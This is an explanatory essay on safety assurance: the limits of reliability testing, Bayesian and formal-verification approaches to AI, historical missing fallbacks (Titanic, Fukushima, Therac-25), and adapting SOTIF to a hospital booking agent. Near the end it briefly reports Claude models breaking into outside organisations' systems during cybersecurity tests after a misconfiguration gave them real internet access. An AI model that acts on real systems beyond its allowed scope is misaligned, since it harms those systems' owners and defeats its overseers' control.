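After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 hours without one. The same rule applies to distance. If a test fleet has driven 300 million miles without unintended braking, and customers then drive 3 billion miles in the first year, the chance that they also see none is about 9%.

Butler and Finelli applied this to aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single copy of a program that just meets this requirement would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

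Finding and fixing faults during the test does not save enough time. Testers find the common faults first, so the remaining ones are rarer and each repair helps less. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the total test time after 40 failures was 22 times the program's expected running time before the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate had fallen steeply over its first six recorded repairs. They estimated that it would have needed 23 repairs to meet the aircraft requirement, and that finding the last fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

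Some systems are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program which receives one input a day in use, but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on the debate and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They also complained that other writers had wrongly said they set a fixed limit on what testing can show, when they had argued that the limit varies with the system and the evidence. After billions of simulated runs, the main doubts are whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. If the marking program misses one dangerous behaviour in 1,000, running the test for longer will not reveal the mistake.

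### What a software update does to old evidence

All of these calculations apply to a system that does not change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the strict rule that testing supports a claim about reliability only if it used the same version of the software. Under that rule, a company that needs 14 years for a test will never finish it if it changes the software every week. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, warned that earlier experience may be invalidated by every change in the surroundings and every software update, perhaps weekly.

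Discarding all the old evidence seems excessive after a minor update, such as a change to the dashboard's colour. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) offers a way to keep part of it. Its example is a vehicle that has operated safely through the winter and now has to operate in the same city in summer. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 scenarios without failure in winter count for about as much as 120 in summer. More winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

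The vehicle in this example does not change, and the team leaves software changes for future work. Earlier papers by some of the same researchers cover improved vehicles, but they assume that the change was probably an improvement. When a learned model gets a large update, an assessor often wants to find out whether that assumption is true.

### Releasing a system with some doubt left

If testing alone cannot show before release that the unknown remainder is negligible, a company can draw on other evidence, limit early use, and keep monitoring the system. The winter example relies on conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with what assessors already believe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method to self-driving cars, using prior evidence such as the verification of their safety subsystems. An ordinary Bayesian calculation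 requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify all of those in detail. With the conservative method, the assessor makes only one or two statements about the failure rate, then assumes the least favourable set of probabilities that fits them.

Suppose that before the road test an assessor is 90% sure that a car brakes unintentionally no more than once per billion miles. The limit is one event per 100 million. The least favourable use of the other 10% is to suppose that the car is only just over the limit, since a car like that is the hardest bad car to detect. After d miles without an event, the assessor's confidence that the car is within the limit is

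0.9e^(−εd) / (0.9e^(−εd) + 0.1e^(−λd))

where ε is one per billion miles and λ one per 100 million. Confidence reaches 95% after about 83 million miles, compared with 300 million for the zero-failure test. (Unlike the 95% in that test, this one is a degree of belief about the car.) An assessor who started out only 50% sure would need about 327 million miles, so the saving comes entirely from the strong initial belief.

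A company might base that belief on its record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and the assessor knows nothing else, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify the 90%. But a project counts as a success only if its product was that reliable, so the company would already have had to establish this for all eight products. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure that similarity.

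If doubt remains, a company can release the system in stages. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) both describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping. The company starts with little exposure, and each period of safe operation supports a somewhat larger next step. Under the t₀/(t₀ + t) rule, if each stage adds only a tenth of the distance already driven without failure, the chance of completing that stage without a failure is about 91%, even for an assessor with no other evidence. Bishop and colleagues consider some such practice inevitable because safety claims made before release have a real chance of being wrong. The drawback is that members of the public take part in the experiment.

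Burton and McDermid propose rules for managing such an experiment. They distinguish three sources of doubt: the specification may be wrong, the technology may behave unpredictably, and the argument for safety may itself have gaps. Some of these gaps are invisible from inside the system, so someone outside must look for them. Under their scheme, the manufacturer defines risk indicators at release, the operator tracks them, and a regulator acts if the accident rate exceeds its target. The regulator works with the manufacturer if only that company's cars cause the trouble, but if every make has the same problem, the regulations probably need to change.

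This answers Koopman and Widen's objection fairly well, since it does not require anyone to finish the specification before release. UL 4600, the standard they prefer on this point, also requires companies to track safety indicators in use. But monitoring for rare accidents is slow. Burton and McDermid mention a target of one hazardous event per 10 million hours. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would meet that target with one event every 100 days. If the true rate were ten times the target, an event would occur about every ten days, and the regulator might need weeks to be sure it wasn't just bad luck. Monitoring also works poorly when the first event could be a catastrophe.

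Burton and McDermid therefore want systems that can withstand unforeseen events, and they criticise ISO 21448 for not addressing this. The criticism is a little harsh, because clause 8 of the standard includes restrictions and handovers, although the standard does not always require them. Burton and McDermid also limit their proposal to machine learning that performs specific tasks in a well-defined context.

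### What a proof covers

A test can only sample the situations a system will encounter, but a mathematical proof can cover an unlimited number of them. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying software and proving things about it. On a web page about its work in this field, NASA concluded that developers of life-critical systems have "no choice" but to use these methods, because nobody can measure such high reliability.

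*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) extends this ambition to AI. It proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee with three components. A safety specification states what must not happen. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes, either with certainty or with a stated probability.

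In the earlier hospital example, a sound proof allowed an overdose because the specification was wrong. A wrong world model can have the same effect. Suppose the specification sets a correct maximum dose per kilogram of body weight, and the world model includes the assumption that each patient's recorded weight is within 5% of the true one. The verifier proves that, under that assumption, the agent always obeys the limit. Then a nurse weighs a 20-kilogram child on a scale set to pounds and enters 44. Although the proof contains no mistake, the agent may now release more than twice the child's maximum dose.

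Critics of guaranteed safe AI focus on this gap. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, names Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson as the proposal's most substantive critics.

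The proposal gives a partial answer. It says that a world model does not have to be complete, and that where possible it should err on the side of caution by allowing for more than will really happen. The hospital could assume that a patient's true weight may be as low as 45% of the recorded one. The proof would then cover cases where pounds were recorded as kilograms, but the agent could not give anyone more than 45% of the usual maximum dose, and many patients would get too little of the drug. Such caution makes the system less useful, and engineers can only allow for errors they have thought of.

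Supporters also argue that, against a deliberate attacker, a proof that covers every attack of a specified type is worth more than any number of tests. This is a real advantage, but attackers can also look for something the proof left out. Böhme mentions a hacker who stole $31 million from the blockchain platform Ethereum in July 2017. Cryptographers had formally proved the protocol sound, but the hacker exploited a flaw in the software that implemented it.

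Littlewood and Strigini distinguished two weaknesses of proofs in 1993. A proof may contain a mistake, and it concerns a formal description of the product rather than the product itself. Computers have greatly reduced the first problem, because a proof checker can verify each step, so users don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. AI has also made such proofs much easier to write. Engineers can now prove more properties and prove them again after each update, which is a clear advantage over road tests that take years.

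Making proofs easier to produce does much less about the second weakness. AI may help engineers find gaps in a specification, but somebody still has to decide what the system should do and check the model's assumptions against the world. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such a record, an assessor has little basis for judging how far to trust a new proof.

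The difficulty is greater for the behaviour of a large AI model than for the software around it. *Containment Verification* (2026) presents a machine-checked guarantee about such software, which holds whatever the AI does, provided an assumption about the software's real-world effects is true. Hatfield-Dodds points out that what people want from the model itself is seldom exact enough to verify. An engineer can easily specify that a language model's next-word probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but cannot easily specify that its advice will do no harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supported further research on formal verification but judged that existing methods could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

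A short inequality shows how much a proof can contribute. Let q be the chance of harm if the specification and the world model are right, and m the chance that either is wrong in a way that matters. Then

chance of harm ≤ q + m

A perfect proof reduces q to zero but does not change m. An assessor who is 99% sure that the specification and the model are correct can therefore claim only that the chance of harm is at most 1%. The true chance may be far lower, but the proof cannot show that.

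Engineers can keep m small by proving a simple property of a small component. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how a system's design can provide more confidence than testing alone. In one such design, a complex main system works alongside a separate safety mechanism simple enough that it may have no faults. The chance that both fail on the same occasion is at most the chance that the main system fails multiplied by the chance that the safety mechanism has any fault. If these are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, this limit is 1 in 100,000, which testers could hardly demonstrate by running the main system alone.

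Multiplying the failure probabilities of the main system and the safety mechanism is safe only if the mechanism's specification is right when the main system fails. A separate dose limiter in the hospital would stop an overdose caused by the agent's miscalculation, but if the child's recorded weight were wrong and the limiter read the same record, it would let the overdose through.

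## How do confident claims lead people to leave out fallbacks?

Organisations often leave out separate safety mechanisms, such as the hospital's dose limiter, because the main system seems so good. A regulator may exempt a well-built system from a requirement, or planners may decide an event is too unlikely to plan for. An organisation may write an emergency plan that satisfies its regulator but would not work. Engineers may remove a safety device because newer technology seems to do the same job.

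After an accident, two kinds of evidence help guard against too readily blaming overconfidence, in hindsight, for a missing fallback. One is a record of the reasons people gave for leaving it out, preferably from before the accident. The other is some reason to think that the fallback would have reduced the harm.

### Exempting ships that were hard to sink

When the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, it had 2,201 people aboard and lifeboat places for 1,178. It was allowed to carry 3,547 people. British rules from 1894 set the number of boats by the ship's tonnage, but the scale stopped at "10,000 and upwards", so a ship of 46,328 tons needed no more boats than one of 10,000. Including a supplement for emigrant ships, the law required 962 places.

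Under Rule 12, the Board of Trade, the ministry in charge of shipping, could already reduce the lifeboat requirement for ships with efficient watertight compartments. In February 1911 the Board's principal ship surveyor, Archer, proposed a stricter scale that also allowed a reduction for compartments. In April the Board asked an advisory committee whether to exempt ships with efficient compartments from carrying any supplementary boats. The committee agreed in July, on condition that the ships had wireless. It advised encouraging ships that were "as unsinkable as possible", in advice reprinted in the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee*.

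| Rules for a ship of the *Titanic*'s size | Places required | With the concession for watertight compartments |
|---|---|---|
| In force since 1894 | 962 | 756 |
| Committee's proposal, 1911 | 1,452 | 830 |
| Archer's proposal, 1911 | about 2,490 | 1,750 |

The committee would have raised the minimum by half for an ordinary ship of this size, but by only about a tenth for one with good compartments.

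The exemption did not affect the *Titanic*. The Board of Trade had not acted on the advice when the ship sailed, and the owners had never applied for the existing reduction under Rule 12. They provided 216 more lifeboat places than the law required.

The failure to update the 1894 scale mattered more, and there is good evidence that confidence contributed to it. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Board of Trade's Administration* quotes at length from the testimony of Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser until 1911, on why he opposed a change. Chalmers said that the Atlantic trade had a clean record, that newer ships were stronger and better divided, and that agreed routes and wireless reduced the danger further. He gave these reasons after the disaster, but in 1886 three of the Board's own officers had already called the boats on emigrant ships "quite inadequate" and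 recommended enough life-saving equipment for everyone aboard.

It is less clear how many people extra boats would have saved. Chalmers also argued that a crew could not launch more boats quickly, and the events of that night partly support this. According to the *Account of the Saving and Rescue of Those Who Survived* from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, the crew had held no proper boat drill, and the first boat left 65 minutes after the collision. The crew was still working on the last two boats when the ship sank. The 18 boats the crew launched had room for 1,084 people but left with only about 652. Many passengers thought they were safer on the ship. Better organisation might therefore have saved several hundred people without extra boats, although more than 1,000 would still have had no place.

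The committee's condition about wireless would not have made up for missing boats. The *Carpathia* answered the *Titanic*'s call but arrived at about 4 a.m., roughly two hours after the last boat left. It could rescue only people who had found a way to stay out of the water.

### Screening out a long power cut

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so most reactors need electricity to keep the fuel cool. Engineers call the loss of both outside power and emergency generators a station blackout.

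In a guideline, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission told designers to plan only for short blackouts. Long ones "need not be considered", it said, because workers could restore the power lines or repair the generators. The Japan Times dates the guideline to 1990, but Miyasaka (2021), who used to work at Japan's atomic energy research institute, gives August 1991 in *Why was Introduction of Station Blackout Regulation Late?* Miyasaka adds that the commission copied the provision unchanged from its 1977 guide.

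A working group then reconsidered the matter. In October 1992 the commission's secretariat asked the power companies to "write a composition" explaining why they did not need measures against blackouts lasting more than 30 minutes. Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, answered that properly managed plants would be safe enough, and mentioned the reliability of emergency power. The Japan Times found that the commission had adopted Tepco's argument. The commission's chairman later apologised for involving the companies in the drafting.

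In its June 1993 report, the working group acknowledged that the United States and France had stricter rules. It judged a blackout less likely in Japan, where the power supply was more reliable, and a severe accident very unlikely because outside power would soon return. It also recommended operator training and a separate risk study for each plant. Miyasaka writes that these recommendations were "completely forgotten".

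Faced with similar doubts, French regulators had prepared for blackouts because they could not show that their plants were reliable enough, whereas Japan's commission treated reliable power as a reason not to prepare. The French wanted to keep the chance of an unacceptable accident below one in a million a year, and in 1977 they tightened the blackout rules because they considered that target impossible to achieve.

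Tepco estimated the chance of a tsunami higher than its plant was designed for at roughly one in 10,000 a year, according to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the Japanese government's inquiry report. The company concluded that the risk was not high, but over 40 years that chance adds up to about one in 250. Japan's preparations for severe accidents, begun in 1992, covered only events that started inside a plant, so they left out earthquakes and tsunamis.

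On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off most of Fukushima Daiichi's power, and three of its six reactors melted down. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) describes operators so poorly equipped that they borrowed torches from nearby homes to read the gauges. Their emergency plans did not mention cooling the reactors with seawater, and this omission caused unnecessary and perhaps critical delays.

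The 1992 request is unusually direct evidence that a claim of reliability led a regulator to omit a requirement. But a stricter guideline might not have saved the reactors. Tepco had already judged that the plant could withstand eight hours without power, and the blackout lasted more than 72. France itself planned for only one day until 1999, when a flood disabled safety equipment at its Blayais plant and the operator extended the scenario to three days.

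Officials in Ibaraki prefecture noticed that a tsunami map showed deeper flooding at another Japanese plant, Tokai Daini, than its designers had assumed. Miyasaka credits the measures that followed with keeping cooling pumps running there in 2011. The two plants did not face the same wave, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that preparing for a flood was practical before the disaster.

### Plans for show

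A fallback can be missing even when an emergency plan exists on paper. The *Titanic* had printed lists assigning each crew member to a boat, but some of the crew had never looked at the lists.

The best-known nuclear example is the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The sociologists Lee Clarke and Charles Perrow studied its evacuation plan in 1996. By Downer's account, they found its assumptions so unrealistic that the plan was better understood as a public performance than as preparation for an accident. Perrow was not a neutral observer, since his own CV (*Charles Perrow CV*) lists work in 1986 as a consultant and witness for the county legislature's effort to stop the plant from opening. His involvement does not make the criticism wrong, but it is a reason to look for other evidence. The plant never entered commercial service, so no accident tested the plan.

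The evidence is more concrete for American guidelines on severe accidents, which cover what operators should do when events unfold in ways the designers did not anticipate. Downer reports that training in them was voluntary, and that at the time of Fukushima the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), did not require operators to show any knowledge of them. A 2011 audit found that plants had largely neglected the guidelines. An operator that expected to need them would probably have practised using them.

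Collins (2022), who spent his career in the British nuclear industry, rejects Downer's charge that nuclear emergency planning is "routinely insincere" in his blog post *Is Nuclear Power Safe?*. He says that mainland Britain holds at least 35 nuclear emergency exercises a year and that he took part in them for about 16 years. He agrees that plans were insufficient, since regulators and companies found a good deal to improve after Fukushima.

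Checking whether an exercise could reveal that a fallback plan does not work is more useful than judging whether the plan was written sincerely, which is hard to tell from outside and may not matter much to the people who would have to carry it out. If a hospital tests its paper forms at noon with extra staff, it learns little about how a night shift would manage after losing its AI agent without warning.

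### Removing a safety device as redundant

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a radiation machine that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did, and equipment on a rotating turntable weakened and spread the beam before it reached the patient. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a massive overdose.

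The Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, devices that physically prevent unsafe operation. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, found that the manufacturer, AECL, decided not to duplicate all of these in the later Therac-25 and relied more on software. AECL's March 1983 safety analysis left out remaining programming errors, on the ground that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion without justifying the figure.

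Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Later estimates put the first two overdoses at between 13,000 and 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical treatment.

Confidence in the machine also slowed the response. The first patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. After the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL could not reproduce the fault. It altered a switch that it suspected was the cause and claimed to have improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude. In February 1986, AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible. A machine in Texas overdosed another patient less than a month later.

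In September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended that a device other than the computer check the position of the Therac-25 radiation machine's turntable, as a fallback. Canada's radiation regulator requested such a device in November, and the clinic's lawyer did the same in January 1986. AECL, the manufacturer, did not install one at the time, and four of the six overdoses came after the consultant's report.

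The Therac-20's software contained the same error that investigators linked to the Texas overdoses, but its hardware interlocks prevented any injuries. Leveson and Turner think the interlocks limited the error's consequences, but this doesn't show that the turntable check would have prevented all four later overdoses, because the Therac-20 had more extensive protections. Leveson and Turner also warn against blaming the accidents on a single cause. For instance, AECL lacked a good way to follow up on reports, and the Therac-25 displayed cryptic error messages so often that operators learned to ignore them.

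In February 1987 AECL announced that it would add a hardware circuit to stop the beam after one pulse if the radiation reached an unsafe level. The circuit would work whatever caused the high dose, and Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent protection against a wide range of hardware and software failures.

AECL's mistake was to let software replace the devices that had protected patients from software errors. A single programming error could then both create a danger and disable the check against it, a common-cause failure. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective 30 years after the accidents, Leveson finds that many engineers still have great confidence in software, and that software often controls the remaining hardware backups. Uber made a similar choice before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, when it disabled a Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving.

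### From "very unlikely" to "not worth planning for"

John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, argues that the nuclear industry made leaving out fallbacks routine. In his account, American regulators originally studied how bad a reactor accident could be. The answers threatened political support for nuclear power, so in the 1960s and 1970s the regulators turned to how likely an accident was. A major study in 1975 combined failure data on individual parts to calculate the failure rate of a whole reactor. Regulators could then separate "credible" accidents, which deserved planning, from "hypothetical" ones, which did not. A former safety director of British Nuclear Fuels went further, saying that "once an accident becomes inconceivable, as far as I am concerned it is ...".

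Brookhaven National Laboratory, the preferred contractor for the 1975 study, called it "charlatanism" to predict such probabilities from so little data, and the regulator replaced the laboratory. In 1978, a review group sponsored by the NRC found that people were misusing the method to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable.

Dropping a fallback because the accident is "hypothetical" sets the fallback's value to zero. The cost comparison from the first section (chance of failure × loss × share of the loss prevented) gives a higher value even when the chance is tiny. Suppose a meltdown would cost $200 billion, and a fallback would prevent half of that loss. If the chance of a meltdown is one in a million a year, the fallback is worth up to $100,000 a year for each reactor, a modest sum that would still pay for some pumps, training and torches.

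The result also depends heavily on the chance of a meltdown. Collins, who defends nuclear power, calculates from past accidents that meltdowns have occurred more than once per 10,000 reactor-years, over 100 times as often as designers claim for new reactors. If the chance were one in 10,000, the same fallback would be worth $10 million a year. The historical rate comes mostly from older designs, and newer reactors may well do better, but nobody has enough operating experience to confirm a rate of one in a million.

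### The case of the AP1000

In *Empires built on sand*, Downer and Ramana (2020) test the argument on the AP1000, a reactor that the NRC certified in 2005 and again, after modifications, in 2011. Its manufacturer, Westinghouse, calculated that each reactor would suffer a core melt once in 2.4 million years and a large release of radioactivity once in 27 million years.

The design handles a blackout well. If normal cooling fails, water from a tank in the roof runs down over the steel vessel that encloses the reactor, while rising hot air draws in cool air from outside. This works for up to 72 hours without electricity. However, the air has to pass through openings in the surrounding concrete building, so the building can't serve as the last barrier against a leak, which it does in older plants.

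Arnold Gundersen, a former industry executive, argued that the openings made the plant depend more on the steel vessel while exposing it to corrosive moisture. Westinghouse replied that inspectors would find any corrosion long before it mattered, and the NRC agreed. Gundersen pointed to plants where inspectors had missed it, such as Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, where corrosion had gone through the containment's metal by the time anyone found it in 2009.

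John Ma, an engineer at the NRC, formally objected to the concrete building itself. About 60% of its wall is made of a type of module that failed a test of whether it would bend without breaking. Westinghouse could not run another test because its facilities were too limited. The NRC answered that the failed test did not suit such a new design, that computer models with cautious assumptions could replace the test Westinghouse could not run, and that the code containing both tests was not mandatory. Ma thought a new design called for more caution, and doubted that anyone could choose cautious assumptions for a structure whose behaviour was poorly understood. The NRC conceded that Ma's changes would make the building more robust, but said it could not insist on them.

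Downer and Ramana argue that the NRC settled both disputes by procedure, and that a figure such as "once in 2.4 million years" rests on many judgements of this kind that it does not show. They do not claim that the AP1000 is less safe than other reactors. Their argument seems right, and it matters because a small doubt about such a figure can greatly raise the estimated risk. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure of the figure but thinks there is a 10% chance that the true rate is one in 10,000 a year. The weighted average is about one in 96,000 a year, roughly 25 times the official estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance of the higher rate.

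They also argue, less convincingly, that any reason to distrust the assessment is also a reason to think the reactor unreliable, since engineers would have used the missing knowledge to improve the design. But engineers can protect against causes of failure they do not understand. The radiation circuit on the Therac-25 works that way, and so does a water tank that needs no power.

Downer and Ramana also looked at how the NRC talks to the public. Its 2004 guidelines advise staff not to say things like "there are no guarantees in life", because such statements contribute to public outrage. According to Downer and Ramana, the agency's experts privately acknowledge the limits of the calculations and prefer to use them to compare designs. The public and the politicians who decide on emergency plans therefore hear a stronger claim than the specialists would make among themselves.

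### The industry's replies

Collins agrees with much of this. He does not believe anyone can calculate probabilities as low as one in a million, because nobody can list every possible accident. He still finds the calculations useful for decisions such as how many pumps a plant needs. In his view, the public shares the blame for the overstatement because it demands absolute assurances and treats any qualification as an admission of danger. He also asks why Downer singles out nuclear power when dams and bridges fail far more often and have killed many more people.

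Collins shows that Downer's comparison of reactors with dams is weak, but the case for fallbacks does not depend on it. If dams fail regularly, people who live below them also need warnings and escape routes.

Shunsuke Kondo, who led several of Japan's nuclear safety panels, gave the inquiry a stronger defence of ignoring very rare events. According to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, Kondo said that for any worst case a critic proposes, someone can imagine a worse one. Engineers therefore need a safety goal that tells them when to stop, and Kondo thought one in a million was the limit of what people could achieve. Some cut-off is necessary, but Tepco's estimate of the probability of an oversized tsunami was 100 times higher than Kondo's limit. The two figures are not directly comparable, because such a wave would not necessarily cause a meltdown, but Kondo's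 limit gave Tepco no clear reason to ignore the wave.

Others defended the industry by treating Fukushima as exceptional. *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014) collects their explanations: an extraordinary natural disaster, failings by Tepco and its regulator, and the plant's design. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, concluded that the accident was preventable and revealed no fatal flaw in nuclear power. Downer replies that any particular crime might have been prevented too, yet nobody expects crime to disappear. Both can be right, because better flood protection might have prevented the Fukushima accident, and another plant may still encounter something its designers overlooked.

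The reforms after 2011 moved some way towards this view. Collins describes stress tests of nuclear plants across Europe, after which Britain acquired mobile pumps and generators for emergencies. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power, partly with portable equipment. It made this a permanent rule in 2019, but the severe-accident guidelines stayed voluntary. Japan created a new regulator, which made measures against severe accidents compulsory in 2013. A portable pump is useful after a flood, an earthquake or an event nobody listed, if it survives and workers can connect it in time.

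### How far should an evacuation plan reach?

The argument about unlikely accidents continues over the size of emergency zones, the areas around reactors where authorities prepare to evacuate or shelter people. For large American reactors, the zone extends about ten miles. In 2023 the NRC adopted a rule allowing smaller zones for small modular reactors and other new designs. The boundary depends on where the projected radiation dose exceeds 1 rem (10 millisieverts) over four days, and for some designs it could be at the site fence.

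Supporters argue, with good reason, that a small reactor contains less radioactive material, so even a bad accident should affect a smaller area. A ten-mile zone would then add cost and alarm without protecting many people.

The NRC's rule lets developers take the likelihood of accidents into account when they calculate the dose used to size the emergency planning zone. Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists object to relying on safety claims for reactors with little or no operating history. If a developer leaves out a severe accident because it is very unlikely, people outside the site boundary lose their evacuation plan based on an estimate that nobody can yet check. It would be safer to set the zone by the largest physically plausible release and use probability to decide how much to spend on preparations within it.

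### When is it reasonable to leave a fallback out?

Nobody can afford a fallback for everything, and some fallbacks do harm. The simplest justification for leaving one out is that it costs more than it is worth even on a pessimistic estimate of the risk. If the hospital's vendor says an outage will happen once in 1,000 years, the hospital can repeat the calculation with once in ten years. If the fallback still costs more than it is worth, the hospital can leave it out without relying on the vendor's estimate.

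It is also reasonable to drop a fallback that would not work. Chalmers made this argument about boats that nobody could launch, although the Board later saw no reason why new ships could not have more launching gear if the designers knew the requirement in advance. Before dropping a fallback, an organisation should find out whether training or a small design change would make it usable.

A third justification for leaving out a fallback is that something else does the same job and fails for different reasons. The AP1000's roof tank replaces pumps that need electricity, so a blackout that stops ordinary cooling should not stop the tank. The Therac-25's software checks did not meet this condition, because an error in the software could defeat them.

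Even a sound decision can become outdated. In 1894 the largest emigrant steamer was the *Lucania*, at 12,952 tons, so the Board of Trade's lifeboat scale, which stopped at 10,000, was nearly adequate. The Board kept that scale while the largest ships more than tripled in size. Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that later changes do not undo them by accident. A company that leaves out a fallback could record its reasons and list the changes that would require it to reconsider, such as a larger ship, a higher flood estimate or a new version of the software.

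## How far does SOTIF fit frontier AI?

ISO wrote the SOTIF standard for vehicles, where the manufacturer decides what a car is for and where it may drive itself. The developer of a frontier model decides much less about its use in advance, since the same model may debug software for one customer and answer patients' questions for another.

Work combining SOTIF with language models has so far covered only vehicles and similar machines. *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (2026) treats SOTIF as part of the safety basis for driver-assistance features that use a language model to interpret a scene, but does not modify the standard. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a safety argument around two ways a language model in a car can fail dangerously. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*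 (2026), AI agents create scenes for a simulator, and a scene counts as a triggering condition if it makes the autonomous system violate a safety constraint. Nobody seems to have published an application of SOTIF to a general-purpose model or an office agent built on one, so the idea that its concepts apply to these systems is an inference.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to answer patients' routine questions and to book, move and cancel appointments. The agent passes anything about symptoms to a nurse and, unlike the agent in the earlier examples, has nothing to do with drugs. It receives about 500 messages a day, of which 25 mention symptoms.

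| SOTIF concept | The hospital's agent | The general-purpose model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended functionality | Manage bookings, answer routine questions, send symptoms to a nurse | Almost anything a customer asks for, within the developer's rules |
| Operational design domain | Messages in English from registered patients about this hospital's clinics | Nearly any language, subject and software tool |
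| Triggering condition | A patient mentions chest pain in the last line of a request to move an appointment | Any text or image, including some that people write in order to cause harm |
| Acceptance criterion | The agent overlooks urgent messages no more often than the booking staff did | No human record to compare with for the worst harms, so developers use levels such as "low" |
| Validation target | 3,000 realistic messages about symptoms without one overlooked | Scores on tests whose connection with harm in use is uncertain |
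| Monitoring in operation | A nurse rereads a sample every day, and staff log complaints | The developer scans records of use but rarely learns what happened to the patient |
| Minimal risk condition | The agent stops, and messages go to an inbox that staff read | No single safe state, because withdrawing the model halts every service built on it |

The hospital can fill in its column because it has chosen a task and so can define what counts as a mistake. But it may struggle to keep the agent inside the operational design domain. A car can measure rain, whereas an agent learns about its situation mainly from text, which may be wrong. When Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, they had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic, a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

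The minimal risk condition also needs more thought for an AI agent than for a car. If the hospital halts its agent after the agent has cancelled a scan but before it has booked the new date, the patient is left with no scan booked. Reaching a safe state has to include finishing or undoing whatever the agent had begun.

### Four messages to the hospital

SOTIF's division of scenarios into four areas carries over to the hospital without much trouble.

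| | Known to the hospital | Unknown to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: a patient asks to move a physiotherapy session to Thursday, and the agent moves it | Area 4: a patient writes half in Polish, and the agent would cope, but nobody has tried it |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: the agent sometimes treats a rescheduling request that ends with "the chest pain is back" as routine | Area 3: a patient's own AI assistant confirms a new scan date with the agent, and the patient never hears about it |

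The hospital can work on the chest pain message right away. It might send every message containing certain words to a nurse and accept some false alarms. It can do nothing specific about the two AI assistants until a patient misses a scan and somebody reads the exchange.

An update to the model can invalidate this knowledge. The hospital knows that the old version moved the physiotherapy session correctly, but a new version might confuse Thursday this week with Thursday next week. Until someone repeats the test, a scenario that was in area 1 may now be in area 3. Carmakers face this problem too, but they normally control their own software, whereas the hospital's model belongs to another company.

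### Upstream and downstream safety

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), University of York safety engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli call the assessment of a model's general capabilities "upstream" safety and the assessment of a system where people use it "downstream" safety. These terms correspond to the two right-hand columns of the first table. The paper illustrates the difference with a humanoid robot. In a care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit its force. In a factory, the people at risk are probably the maintenance staff, who need to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

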